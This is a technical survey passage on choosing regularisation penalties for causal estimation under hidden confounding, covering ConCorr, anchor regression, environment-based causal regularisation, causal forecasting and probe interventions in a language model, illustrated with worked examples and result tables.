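On the confounded data, cross-validation rarely succeeded and failed in more than half of the runs. With so many cases per input, its fit is usually close to the unpenalised one, so a vector of zeros would probably have been better in most of the failed runs. On the unconfounded data, cross-validation and ConCorr did about equally well. ConCorr can handle overfitting too, because overfitting also makes the fitted vector lean towards the low-variance directions.

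The comparison favours ConCorr in two ways. The data came from the same kind of model that the strength estimate assumes, with normally distributed coefficients and randomly mixed sources. Janzing also increased the number of iterations in the cross-validation software, because its default settings shrank the coefficients more than the best predictive fit required. This brought the baseline closer to pure cross-validation but probably made it a worse causal model. When the data were both confounded and scarce, the cross-validated lasso did about as well as ConCorr, probably because it already shrank the coefficients to control sampling noise.

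### An optical device and red wine

Real data with known causal coefficients are hard to find, so Janzing and Schölkopf built an optical device to produce some. A laptop screen shows a webcam image reduced to three by three pixels, and a photodiode in front of the screen measures the brightness. The nine pixel values are the inputs and the measured brightness is the outcome. A randomly varying voltage acts as a confounder by controlling two small lamps, one in front of the webcam and one in front of the photodiode. Because the experimenters recorded the voltage, they could include it in a regression to obtain reference coefficients, and they then withheld it from the method under test.

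ConCorr was tested on 12 datasets from the device. In three of them, the cross-validated fit already had an error of zero. ConCorr clearly reduced the error in three of the other nine and increased it in none.

Two features of the device may help to explain this modest result. The device has only nine inputs, and the method needs many. It also has a single confounder, whereas the estimate assumes at least as many hidden sources as inputs. Janzing and Schölkopf had found that the method tends to underestimate confounding on these data. When the confounder produced the whole relation, the method gave a strength of 0.77 instead of 1, although it correctly gave 0 for a dataset without confounding. If ConCorr underestimates the strength, it will choose too small a penalty and leave the fit closer to the confounded one, which may be why it did no harm.

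The second test used a public dataset on red wine, with 11 measured ingredients as inputs and human taste scores as the outcome. Janzing treated the regression on all 11 ingredients as the true causal model and then dropped alcohol, which has by far the largest coefficient. Because alcohol is correlated with several other ingredients, dropping it confounds the relation between those ingredients and taste. The cross-validated fit then had a relative squared error close to 0.8. ConCorr reduced the error to 0.45 with ridge regression and 0.35 with the lasso.

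The improvement is less impressive given that a vector of zeros would have scored 0.5. In multiples of ‖a‖², the squared error fell from about 4 to 0.82 for ridge and 0.54 for the lasso, while a vector of zeros would have reduced it to 1. So most of the gain came from shrinking a badly confounded fit, and only a little from keeping the correct part of it.

The reference coefficients are also uncertain, because they come from observational data and nobody has checked them with experiments. Janzing and Schölkopf's method did estimate a confounding strength of 0 for the full set of ingredients, but the test is supposed to evaluate that same estimate. Janzing also has to assume that alcohol shares common causes with the other ingredients and does not influence them. After dropping alcohol, Janzing and Schölkopf had estimated a strength of 0.62, somewhat below the 0.8 that Janzing later gave for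 the same data. When they dropped any other single ingredient, the estimate was at or near zero.

### Weaknesses of the strength estimate

The estimate depends on the units of the inputs. Recording a temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees makes its variance 100 times larger and changes the principal directions. When inputs have different units, as the wine ingredients do, rescaling them all to variance 1 is the obvious choice. But Janzing warns against always doing this. If the inputs are uncorrelated, rescaling gives every direction the same variance. The fitted vector then has no low-variance directions to lean towards, so the likelihood is the same for every θ.

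The estimates of confounding strength are also imprecise. Janzing and Schölkopf simulated 10,000 cases with 10, 20, 50 and 100 inputs. The estimates rose with the true strength and slowly became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. They were reasonably good near 0 and 1 but much less so in between, so Janzing and Schölkopf trust the method more for detecting confounding than for measuring its strength, which ConCorr needs. The estimate can also miss confounding entirely if the bias lies in a high-variance direction, as it often does under dense confounding.

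Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength*, found a further problem with the method. It needs many inputs, so that chance features of the coefficients average out, but it also needs many more cases than inputs, because it treats the sample covariances as if they were the true ones. Rendsburg and colleagues showed that if the number of inputs d and the number of cases n grow together, with d/n approaching a constant γ below 1, the estimate is generally inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the true confounding strength however large the dataset becomes.

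One source of error is the estimate of τ, the average of 1/s. Sampling spreads out the estimated variances, so the smallest ones are too small and their inverses too large. Rendsburg and colleagues show that this makes the estimate of τ too large by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). In the example with 100 inputs, where the true strength is 0.68, using 200 cases would double the estimate of τ and give a strength of 0.81 even if θ were exactly right. With 10,000 cases, the estimate of τ would be about 1% too large.

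The estimate of θ is also wrong. The inputs predict only part of what the hidden sources contribute to the outcome, and the rest acts as noise. In a finite sample, least squares fits some of this noise, which adds to the coefficients in low-variance directions just as confounding does. The likelihood has no term for this effect. The estimate of θ converges to the right value only if the number of sources per input satisfies an equation derived by Rendsburg and colleagues, and there is no reason to expect that it does.

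The same method is consistent when it uses the true covariances and the population coefficients ã, provided the inputs' variances are not all equal. Rendsburg and colleagues therefore keep the method and correct the quantities it uses. For τ, they multiply the sample value by 1 − γ. For θ, they use a result from random matrix theory that relates the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix to those of the true one. The likelihood contains the true matrix with θ added to every eigenvalue, so for each θ they calculate how much to add to the sample matrix's eigenvalues instead to get the same answer in the limit. They also estimate the noise from the errors of the least-squares fit and subtract its contribution. Finally, they look for the θ at which the derivative of the corrected log-likelihood is zero, and they prove that this value converges to the true one.

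They report that the correction also helps in simulations of finite size. But the proof gives no rate of convergence and does not cover data with more inputs than cases. It also still assumes random, unrelated coefficients, which they warn is a strong assumption. The correction would have mattered little in ConCorr's main simulation, because γ was 0.03. An analyst who uses the corrected strength has to allow for overfitting separately, whereas the original estimate already partly allows for it.

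### When some interventions are available

Cross-validation becomes useful again once some of the data come from interventions, because the analyst can hold out interventional cases. Even an experiment far too small to estimate 100 coefficients may be large enough to choose one penalty.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* to decide how much weight to give observational data. Their main example is the LaLonde data on a job-training programme. In the experiment, participants earned about $1,800 more on average than the 260 people in the control group. A survey includes another 2,490 people who did not take part, but they earned much more to begin with, and comparing participants with them gives an estimated effect of −$15,200.

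The method estimates the control group's average earnings as a weighted average of the experimental and survey figures. To choose the weight, Yang and colleagues divide the experimental controls into five parts, combine the average of four parts with the survey average, and see how well the result predicts the fifth. When they did not adjust the survey data, the selected weight on the survey was always at or near zero. When they adjusted the data for respondents' recorded characteristics, the weight averaged 0.77 over many random divisions.

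They prove that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the size of the experiment, however biased the observational data are. The experiment alone achieves the same rate. In the simplest setting, they also prove that no method in a certain class of robust methods can achieve a faster rate, even when the observational data are unbiased. The observational data can therefore reduce the error by some factor, but they can't replace a larger experiment.

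Sometimes the analyst has no experiment but has observations from two environments. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, fit one linear model to both environments and add a penalty based on how its squared error differs between them. Without the penalty, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. With a very large penalty, the coefficients depend only on how the covariances differ between the environments. They choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation.

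The sign-reversal example shows when a very large penalty helps. With such a penalty, the slope is the change in the covariance of X and Y between environments divided by the change in the variance of X. If the noise N in the input has variance 4 instead of 1 in the second environment, the variance of X rises from 10 to 13 and the covariance rises from −20 to −17. The slope is then 3/3 = 1, the causal slope, while least squares on the pooled data gives −1.6. If the variance of the hidden cause Z doubles instead, the variance of X rises by 9 and the covariance falls by 21. The slope is then −2.3, which is further from 1 than the pooled slope of −2.1. The penalty leads to the causal slope only if the covariance between the input and the unobserved part of the outcome is the same in both environments. Berarducci and colleagues therefore treat stable prediction and causal estimation as separate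 goals.

### Probes inside a neural network

Researchers can easily intervene on the inside of a neural network, so they can directly compare a penalty chosen for prediction with one chosen for causal estimation. While a network processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a regression that predicts some quantity, such as a person's year of birth, from these activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the quantity, but the network may not use that information in the way the probe does. Researchers can test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the network's output changes accordingly.

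Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this for probes with and without a ridge penalty. They gave one of their networks, the language model Llama-2-7B, 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999, each ending just before the digit for the decade. The probe used 4,096 activations from one layer. To intervene, they took the activations for one person and replaced the component along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's activations. If the network uses this direction for the birth year, its answer should move to the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the squared difference, in decades, between the network's answer and that target.

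The other network was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Other researchers had trained it to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The probe had to recover the probabilities of the three states given the sequence so far. Because the process is known, so is the correct output after any intervention.

For comparison, Emneby and colleagues trained a third set of directions on the outcomes of interventions, without regard to how well they predict the target. The ridge probes are in between. Their coefficients were fitted only to predict the target, but with the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss.

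| Network and direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B: no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B: ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B: trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |
| Small transformer: no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| Small transformer: ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer: trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error on the data used to fit it, but intervening along its direction barely changed the output. Its intervention loss in Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge cut this loss by about half and came close to the directions trained on interventions. In Llama, the ridge direction was 26° from the trained one, while the unpenalised direction was 85° from it.

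This again happens because least squares turns even a tiny covariance into a large coefficient if the direction's variance is tiny too. In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. In Llama, the weight was spread over many directions, and a search over all combinations of the 100 with the most weight found none that would move the output.

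These spurious covariances need not come from a hidden common cause. In Llama, most of them were no larger than sampling noise would produce, and held-out data exposed the problem. An unpenalised probe fitted to 80% of the prompts had an error of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error stayed near 0.28. Sampling noise can't explain the covariance in the small transformer, because the data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The paper does not identify its source. In a separate test on held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error and almost no effect on the output. Cross-validation would therefore have chosen the wrong probe, as it does under confounding.

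As the penalty grew, the intervention loss first fell and then rose in both networks, while the prediction error on the fitted data rose throughout. Choosing the largest penalty, or the direction with the highest variance, would therefore have missed the best probe. In Llama, the best ridge probe gave little weight to the direction of highest variance, which varied about 6,700 times as much as the probe's own direction.

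Emneby and colleagues used the same data to choose the penalty and to report its intervention loss. The reported loss for the ridge probes is probably only slightly too low as a result, since the researchers chose among about a dozen penalties. A larger limitation is that even the best directions in Llama left nearly half of the original intervention loss. The study also covers only one language model, and all its probes predict continuous quantities, whereas most probes used in practice are classifiers.

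## Which interventions an observational fit survives

Most of the interventions discussed so far replace the mechanism that sets the input. If the hotel owner sets the price by coin toss, the season no longer influences it. Many interventions are milder and leave the old mechanism in place. A hotel tax raises the price of every night, but the hotel still charges more in peak season, so the price remains evidence about the season. Because an observational fit relies on that evidence, it remains partly useful.

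### Adding a shift to the input

In the sign-reversal example, the causal slope is 1 and the fitted slope is −2. Now let an outside influence add an independent shift S, with mean zero and variance v, to the input:

X = 3Z + N + S

Y = X − 10Z + ε

The fitted line's error becomes −Z + 3N + 3S + ε, so its loss is 11 + 9v. The causal line's error is still −10Z + ε, so its loss is 101 for every v. The fitted line therefore predicts better when v < 10. At v = 10, the shift has doubled the variance of the input.

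A line with slope w has a loss of

(10 + v)(1 − w)² − 60(1 − w) + 101

which is smallest at w = 1 − 30/(10 + v).

| Shift variance v | Loss of fitted slope −2 | Loss of slope −0.5 | Loss of causal slope 1 | Best slope | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 33.5 | 101 | −2 | 11 |
| 10 | 101 | 56 | 101 | −0.5 | 56 |
| 30 | 281 | 101 | 101 | 0.25 | 78.5 |
| 90 | 821 | 236 | 101 | 0.7 | 92 |

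At v = 10, the fitted and causal lines tie at 101, but a line between them has a loss of only 56.

With a single input, the fit breaks even when the shift adds as much variance as the input originally had, however strong the confounding. With several inputs, it breaks even when the shift adds as much variance to XΓ, the biased part of the prediction, as XΓ originally had. A shift that is small overall can therefore make the fit predict badly if it moves the inputs in a direction in which they hardly varied and the bias is large.

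Replacing the mechanism has no break-even point. If someone sets X at random with variance t, the fit's loss is 101 + 9t, which is above 101 for any positive t.

All these losses measure forecasts of individual outcomes. The fitted line gets the effect of the shift wrong, however small the shift is, because it predicts that Y falls by two units when X is raised by one, and Y actually rises by one. Someone who knows the shift S in each case can use both slopes and predict Y as S − 2(X − S), which has a loss of 11 for every v.

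### When the causal function is the safest choice

An analyst who doesn't know which intervention will occur can look for the function with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of possible interventions. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when that function is the causal one. In their model, the hidden causes add a term to the outcome, and interventions act only on the inputs or on recorded outside variables that influence the inputs. An intervention is confounding-removing if it makes the inputs independent of the hidden causes, and confounding-preserving if the hidden causes still contribute to the inputs as they did before, which happens when an intervention shifts the inputs.

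If the set of interventions contains at least one that removes confounding, no function has a lower worst-case loss than the causal function. The causal function's error consists only of the hidden contribution and noise, which these interventions do not change, so its loss is the same under all of them. Under the intervention that removes confounding, every other function's loss is at least as high. Among linear functions, the causal one is also the unique best choice if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

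When all the interventions are shifts of limited size, a function other than the causal one or the fit is usually safer. For shifts with a variance of up to 10, a slope of −0.5 has a worst-case loss of 56, compared with 101 for both the causal line and the fit. But once the variance exceeds 30, the slope of −0.5 does worse than the causal slope. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a function chosen for one set of interventions never has a higher worst-case loss than the causal function on any part of that set, but its worst-case loss can be higher outside the set.

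*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) addresses changes in the inputs, a problem that is usually handled by reweighting the training cases. Hidden confounders make the right weights unknowable, so the method minimises the worst-case loss over a range of possible weights. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies interventions that respond to the predictor, in a setting with no hidden variables, and finds that existing guarantees for fixed kinds of intervention do not directly apply there.

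### What the analyst can learn from the records

An analyst can know that the causal function is the safest choice without knowing what that function is. Christiansen and colleagues therefore ask when a single function comes close to the lowest worst-case loss in every model that fits the records. No function does this in the sign-reversal example if the analyst has only X and Y. Their main results assume that the records determine the causal function at all observed input values, for instance through an instrumental variable.

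Given this, the analyst can find a safe function in two cases, as long as the inputs stay within the observed range. If every intervention in the set preserves the confounding, the analyst can work out the distribution of the data after each one and use those distributions to find a safe function. If at least one intervention removes the confounding, the causal function is safe.

Interventions that make the input depend on the hidden cause in a new way are harder for an observational fit to survive. For example, a hotel might switch to pricing software that follows demand differently from the old manager. Christiansen and colleagues construct models in which the observational data determine the causal slope but not the scale of the hidden cause. When the input then depends directly on that cause, these models make different predictions, and any slope other than the causal one can predict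 arbitrarily badly in some of them.

Inputs outside the observed range need a further assumption about how the causal function continues. If it could be any continuous function, the error there could be arbitrarily large. If it is a straight line, its values within the range determine it everywhere. If all we know is that its slope never exceeds K in size, the error is still limited, because two such functions that agree at the nearest observed input differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. The excess worst-case loss is therefore at most 4K²δ² for interventions that remove the confounding and set inputs at most δ outside the observed range. For example, if a price change of one euro never alters occupancy by more than half a point, the estimate at €20 above the highest recorded price could be off by up to 20 points.

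### Anchor regression

In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) use the shifts already present in the data to derive a predictor for use under bounded shifts. The analyst needs a recorded variable A, the anchor, such as experimental batch or location, that influences the system from outside. Unlike an instrumental variable, the anchor may also influence the outcome or the hidden causes directly.

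The method splits each prediction error into the part that A predicts linearly and the rest, and gives the first part a weight of γ:

loss = E[(error not explained by A)²] + γ E[(error explained by A)²]

In their linear model, this penalised loss equals the worst-case loss over shifts in the directions the anchor moves the system, with squared size up to γ times what the anchor produced in the training data. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes γ as the factor by which the analyst multiplies the observed heterogeneity.

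In anchor regression, setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares, which already protects against shifts as large as those in the training data. Setting γ to 0 removes the anchor's influence from the data before the fit, and letting γ grow without limit gives the instrumental-variable estimate.

In one example, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the input is A + H + noise, and the outcome is the input + 2H + noise, where H is hidden and each noise term has variance 1. The table gives the losses when a fixed shift replaces A.

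| Weight γ | Slope | Loss with no shift | Loss with a shift of 1.8 | Loss with a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Infinite (causal slope) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Compared with least squares, γ = 5 increases the error by 0.8 when nothing shifts and reduces it by 2.4 at a shift of 3. The causal slope does better only for shifts above about 3.5.

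The causal slope can also do poorly under shifts of any size if they act on something other than the input. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the shift moves the hidden cause, and the causal coefficient does worse than least squares however large the shift is. The same happens in the sign-reversal example if the shift adds variance v to Z instead of to X. The fitted line then has a loss of 11 + v, and the causal line has a loss of 101 + 100v. The most stable slope is −2.33, which has a constant loss of about 12.1 and is even further from the causal slope than the fitted slope is.

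The analyst still has to choose γ, and the right value depends on how large future shifts will be. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization* suggests leaving out one recorded environment at a time and choosing the γ with the lowest worst-case loss across the left-out environments. This works to the extent that future environments differ from the recorded ones about as much as the recorded ones differ from each other.

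### Two environments and no anchor

Sometimes the analyst has data from two environments but no record of what changed between them. Kania and Wit (2022), whose paper has the same title as Janzing's *Causal Regularization*, assume that one environment is undisturbed and that an unknown shift moved the inputs in the other. Berarducci and colleagues extend Kania and Wit's method to any two environments with finite variances, whether or not a causal model describes them.

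To derive the extension, let b be the vector formed by appending −1 to the coefficients β. The loss of the linear predictor in environment e is then bᵀM_e b, where the matrix M_e contains the average products of all pairs of variables, including the outcome. Let R₊ be the pooled risk, the sum of the losses in the two environments, and let R_Δ be the difference between those losses. M₊ and M_Δ are the corresponding matrices.

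The difference can be negative for some predictors, which would make it useless as a penalty. Berarducci and colleagues therefore replace it with a convexified version, R_Δ⁺, in which a difference between the environments counts as positive in every direction of the inputs. Its matrix is M_Δ⁺. They then consider every environment whose matrix satisfies

M_e ≼ ½M₊ + (γ/2)M_Δ⁺

The symbol ≼ means that bᵀMb is no larger on the left than on the right, whatever b is. Inserting the predictor's own b shows that its loss in any such environment is at most ½R₊ + (γ/2)R_Δ⁺. A normal distribution whose matrix equals the right-hand side belongs to the set and reaches this limit, so

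worst-case loss = ½R₊(β) + (γ/2)R_Δ⁺(β)

For the sign-reversal example, take one environment without a shift and one with shift variance v = 10. Half the pooled risk is the average of the two losses, which equals the loss at v = 5. The losses differ by 10(1 − w)², so the penalty adds 5γ(1 − w)². The total equals the loss at v = 5 + 5γ.

| γ | Shift variance 5 + 5γ | Chosen slope | Loss without a shift | Worst-case loss |
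|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled least squares) | 5 | −1 | 21 | 41 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.5 | 33.5 | 56 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 51 | 71 |
| 9 | 50 | 0.5 | 73.5 | 86 |
| Infinite | No limit | 1 | 101 | 101 |

The guarantee does not cover interventions that replace the mechanism. With γ = 1, the chosen slope of −0.5 has a guaranteed loss of 56, but its loss is 123.5 if someone sets X at random with variance 10. The guarantee still fails for this intervention at any larger finite γ, because the guaranteed loss stays below 101 and no predictor can have a loss below 101 once X carries no information about Z.

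Anchor regression could not have used the difference between these two environments. With the environment label as the anchor, its penalty depends only on the average error in each environment. Both averages are zero here, so anchor regression would return the pooled slope of −1 for every γ. Berarducci and colleagues also use changes in the variances and covariances.

### A different penalty from ridge

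Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, whereas these penalties apply to errors that change between environments. With a single input, ridge can only shrink the coefficient towards zero, but a penalty on changing errors can also reverse its sign and then increase its magnitude, as in the last table.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain that ridge also has a worst-case interpretation, as protection against new measurement error in the inputs. In the sign-reversal example, suppose a faulty instrument adds variance v to the recorded X, while the outcome keeps responding to the true X. This adds w²v to the loss, exactly like a ridge penalty, and the best slope becomes −20/(10 + v), which is −1 at v = 10 and approaches 0 as v grows. If the true X had shifted instead, the best slope would be −0.5 at v = 10 and would approach the causal slope of 1 as v grows.

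### When the limit is causal

Berarducci and colleagues give three conditions under which the limit for large γ consists of the causal coefficients:

- The average outcome, given its direct causes, is the same linear function of those causes in every environment.
- The average product of each input with the causal model's error is the same in every environment.
- The environments differ in every direction of the inputs.

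The first condition rules out most hidden confounding, because it makes the causal model's error uncorrelated with the direct causes. But the last two conditions are enough for the result. In the example with v = 0 and v = 10, the average outcome given X is −2X in one environment and −0.5X in the other, so the first condition fails. The limit is still the causal slope, because the average product of X and the error is −30 in both environments.

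In one of their simulations, the second condition fails. The outcome depends on X₁ and a hidden cause, X₂ is an effect of the outcome, and the second environment shifts the outcome as well as both inputs. The causal coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0, but the limit is close to 0.44 and −0.92. The predictor is stable across the two environments, partly because it uses X₂, which has no effect on the outcome.

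Cross-validation doesn't settle how far to go towards the limit. Berarducci and colleagues choose the γ with the smallest convexified difference on held-out cases. With unlimited data, this difference is smallest at the limit, so the procedure selects the largest γ available. With less data, it may select a smaller γ because the limit is hard to estimate. The selected γ therefore reflects how precisely the data determine the limit, and an analyst with an idea of the size of future shifts has to account for it separately.

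### Perturbed cells and a light tunnel

Berarducci and colleagues tested their predictions on single human retinal cells, using nine genes' activity to predict the activity of a tenth. One training environment had 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention, and the other had 1,120 cells in which researchers had perturbed one of four input genes. They used a further 417 perturbations as test environments.

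| Training cells | Selected γ | Test environments where least squares had the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.93 | About 75% |
| 100 per environment | 0.28 | 23% |

With all the cells, least squares usually did slightly better, while causal regularisation had larger gains in a few environments. This is roughly what one would expect from a method designed to protect against bad cases. But by an approximate classification, only 198 of the 417 test environments fell within the set that the guarantee covers at the selected γ. Causal regularisation's better result with 100 cells per environment is probably due in large part to ordinary protection against sampling noise. The experiment compared the method only with least squares, so it doesn't show whether ridge would have done as well.

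The second test was about finding causes. It used a light tunnel, a physical device with a known causal graph, built for testing causal methods. The outcome was the infrared intensity at one sensor, which has five direct causes among 17 recorded inputs. The researchers had 53 environments with 1,000 observations each and fitted a model to each of the 1,378 possible pairs of environments. For 521 pairs, they selected γ = 0 by cross-validation, which is least squares. In the other 857, causal regularisation and least squares both found about 3.2 of the five causes on average, but causal regularisation wrongly selected about 3.8 of the 12 other inputs, compared with 4.3 for least squares.

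This improvement is small, and its reported p-value of about 10⁻¹² is hard to trust because the same 53 environments recur in all the pairs. Berarducci and colleagues point out that none of the inputs is an effect of the outcome, so least squares has fewer sources of error.

### Rare combinations without confounding

A fit can also fail under intervention when there are no hidden confounders. *Causal Forecasting*, by Vankadara and colleagues, studies this failure in autoregressive forecasts. It comes entirely from estimation error, since an autoregressive model fitted to unlimited data would be correct under interventions too.

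Consider a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, with an overall variance of 1. The noise has variance 0.19, which is the lowest possible forecasting loss. Suppose a model fitted to a limited sample predicts 0.4 times the last value plus 0.5 times the one before. Its loss is only 0.24, because successive values are usually close. If someone instead draws the last value at random, independently of the one before, large jumps become common and the loss rises to 0.69.

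For forecasts of one series from its own past, the general bound on the gap between the two losses is

(2κ − 1) × (forecasting loss − noise variance)

where κ is the same eigenvalue ratio as in their bound for finite samples. In the example, κ is 19 and the bound is 37 × 0.05 = 1.85, about four times the actual gap of 0.45. Vankadara and colleagues show that some processes come within a small constant factor of the bound. As a series gets closer to instability, κ can grow without limit.

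The second factor of the bound vanishes as the fit approaches the true model, so more data close the gap unless there is hidden confounding. The gap also shrinks exponentially with the time since the intervention if the process and the fitted model are both stable.

Vankadara and colleagues then looked for the same weakness in three types of neural network (DeepAR, WaveNet and a transformer). They used hourly series from a forecasting competition, electricity consumption and road traffic, and replaced the last value before each forecast with one from another series or from earlier in the same series. Because nobody knows what would have happened after such a change, they trained two networks of each type and measured how much the two forecasts differed. If the forecasts differ, at least one must be wrong.

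For some network types, the disagreement was much larger after the change than on the original data. WaveNet's was about ten times as large when the new value came from another series, while the transformers' hardly changed. The networks' own uncertainty often rose too. On the competition data, when the value came from another series, the average width of the 80% prediction intervals rose from 1,254 to 3,445 for WaveNet and from 940 to 1,329 for DeepAR. A wider interval can therefore be a sign of an unfamiliar input.

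Neither signal would reveal hidden confounding. Any two models fitted to enough data from the sign-reversal example would give the same slope, −2, with narrow intervals, and both would mispredict what happens when someone sets X.

### Prediction intervals for a changed environment

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, build prediction intervals for a new environment in which the analyst has the inputs but not the outcomes. With one input, their model is

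Y = βX + K(X − μ) + noise

where μ is the average input in the environment and β is the causal slope. The second term uses a case's deviation from the average as evidence about the hidden causes. In the sign-reversal example, β is 1 and K is −3. If a constant shift moves the average input to μ, the model predicts μ − 2(X − μ), with a loss of 11 however large the shift. The new inputs reveal μ, so the analyst does not have to guess the size of future shifts, as anchor regression requires.

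To separate β from K, the analyst needs training environments with different average inputs. With several inputs, these averages must span the input space. For a single input, one environment with a non-zero average is enough, but only because the model has no intercept.

If the average is zero, the two terms merge, and the sign-reversal records determine only the sum, β + K = −2. A frequentist estimate becomes unstable as the average approaches zero. The Bayesian version of García Meixide and Ríos Insua still returns intervals, but the prior increasingly determines how the −2 splits into β and K, and therefore the predictions for a shifted environment. In their simulations, which covered four sample sizes and three numbers of inputs, the intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should.

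The method also assumes that the covariance between the inputs and the unobserved part of the outcome is the same in training and test environments. Shifts preserve this covariance, but replacing the mechanism sets it to zero. If X is set at random with its old variance of 10, the error variance predicted by the model in the example is still 11, but the actual error variance is 191. The model's 95% prediction intervals would contain the outcome only about 36% of the time.
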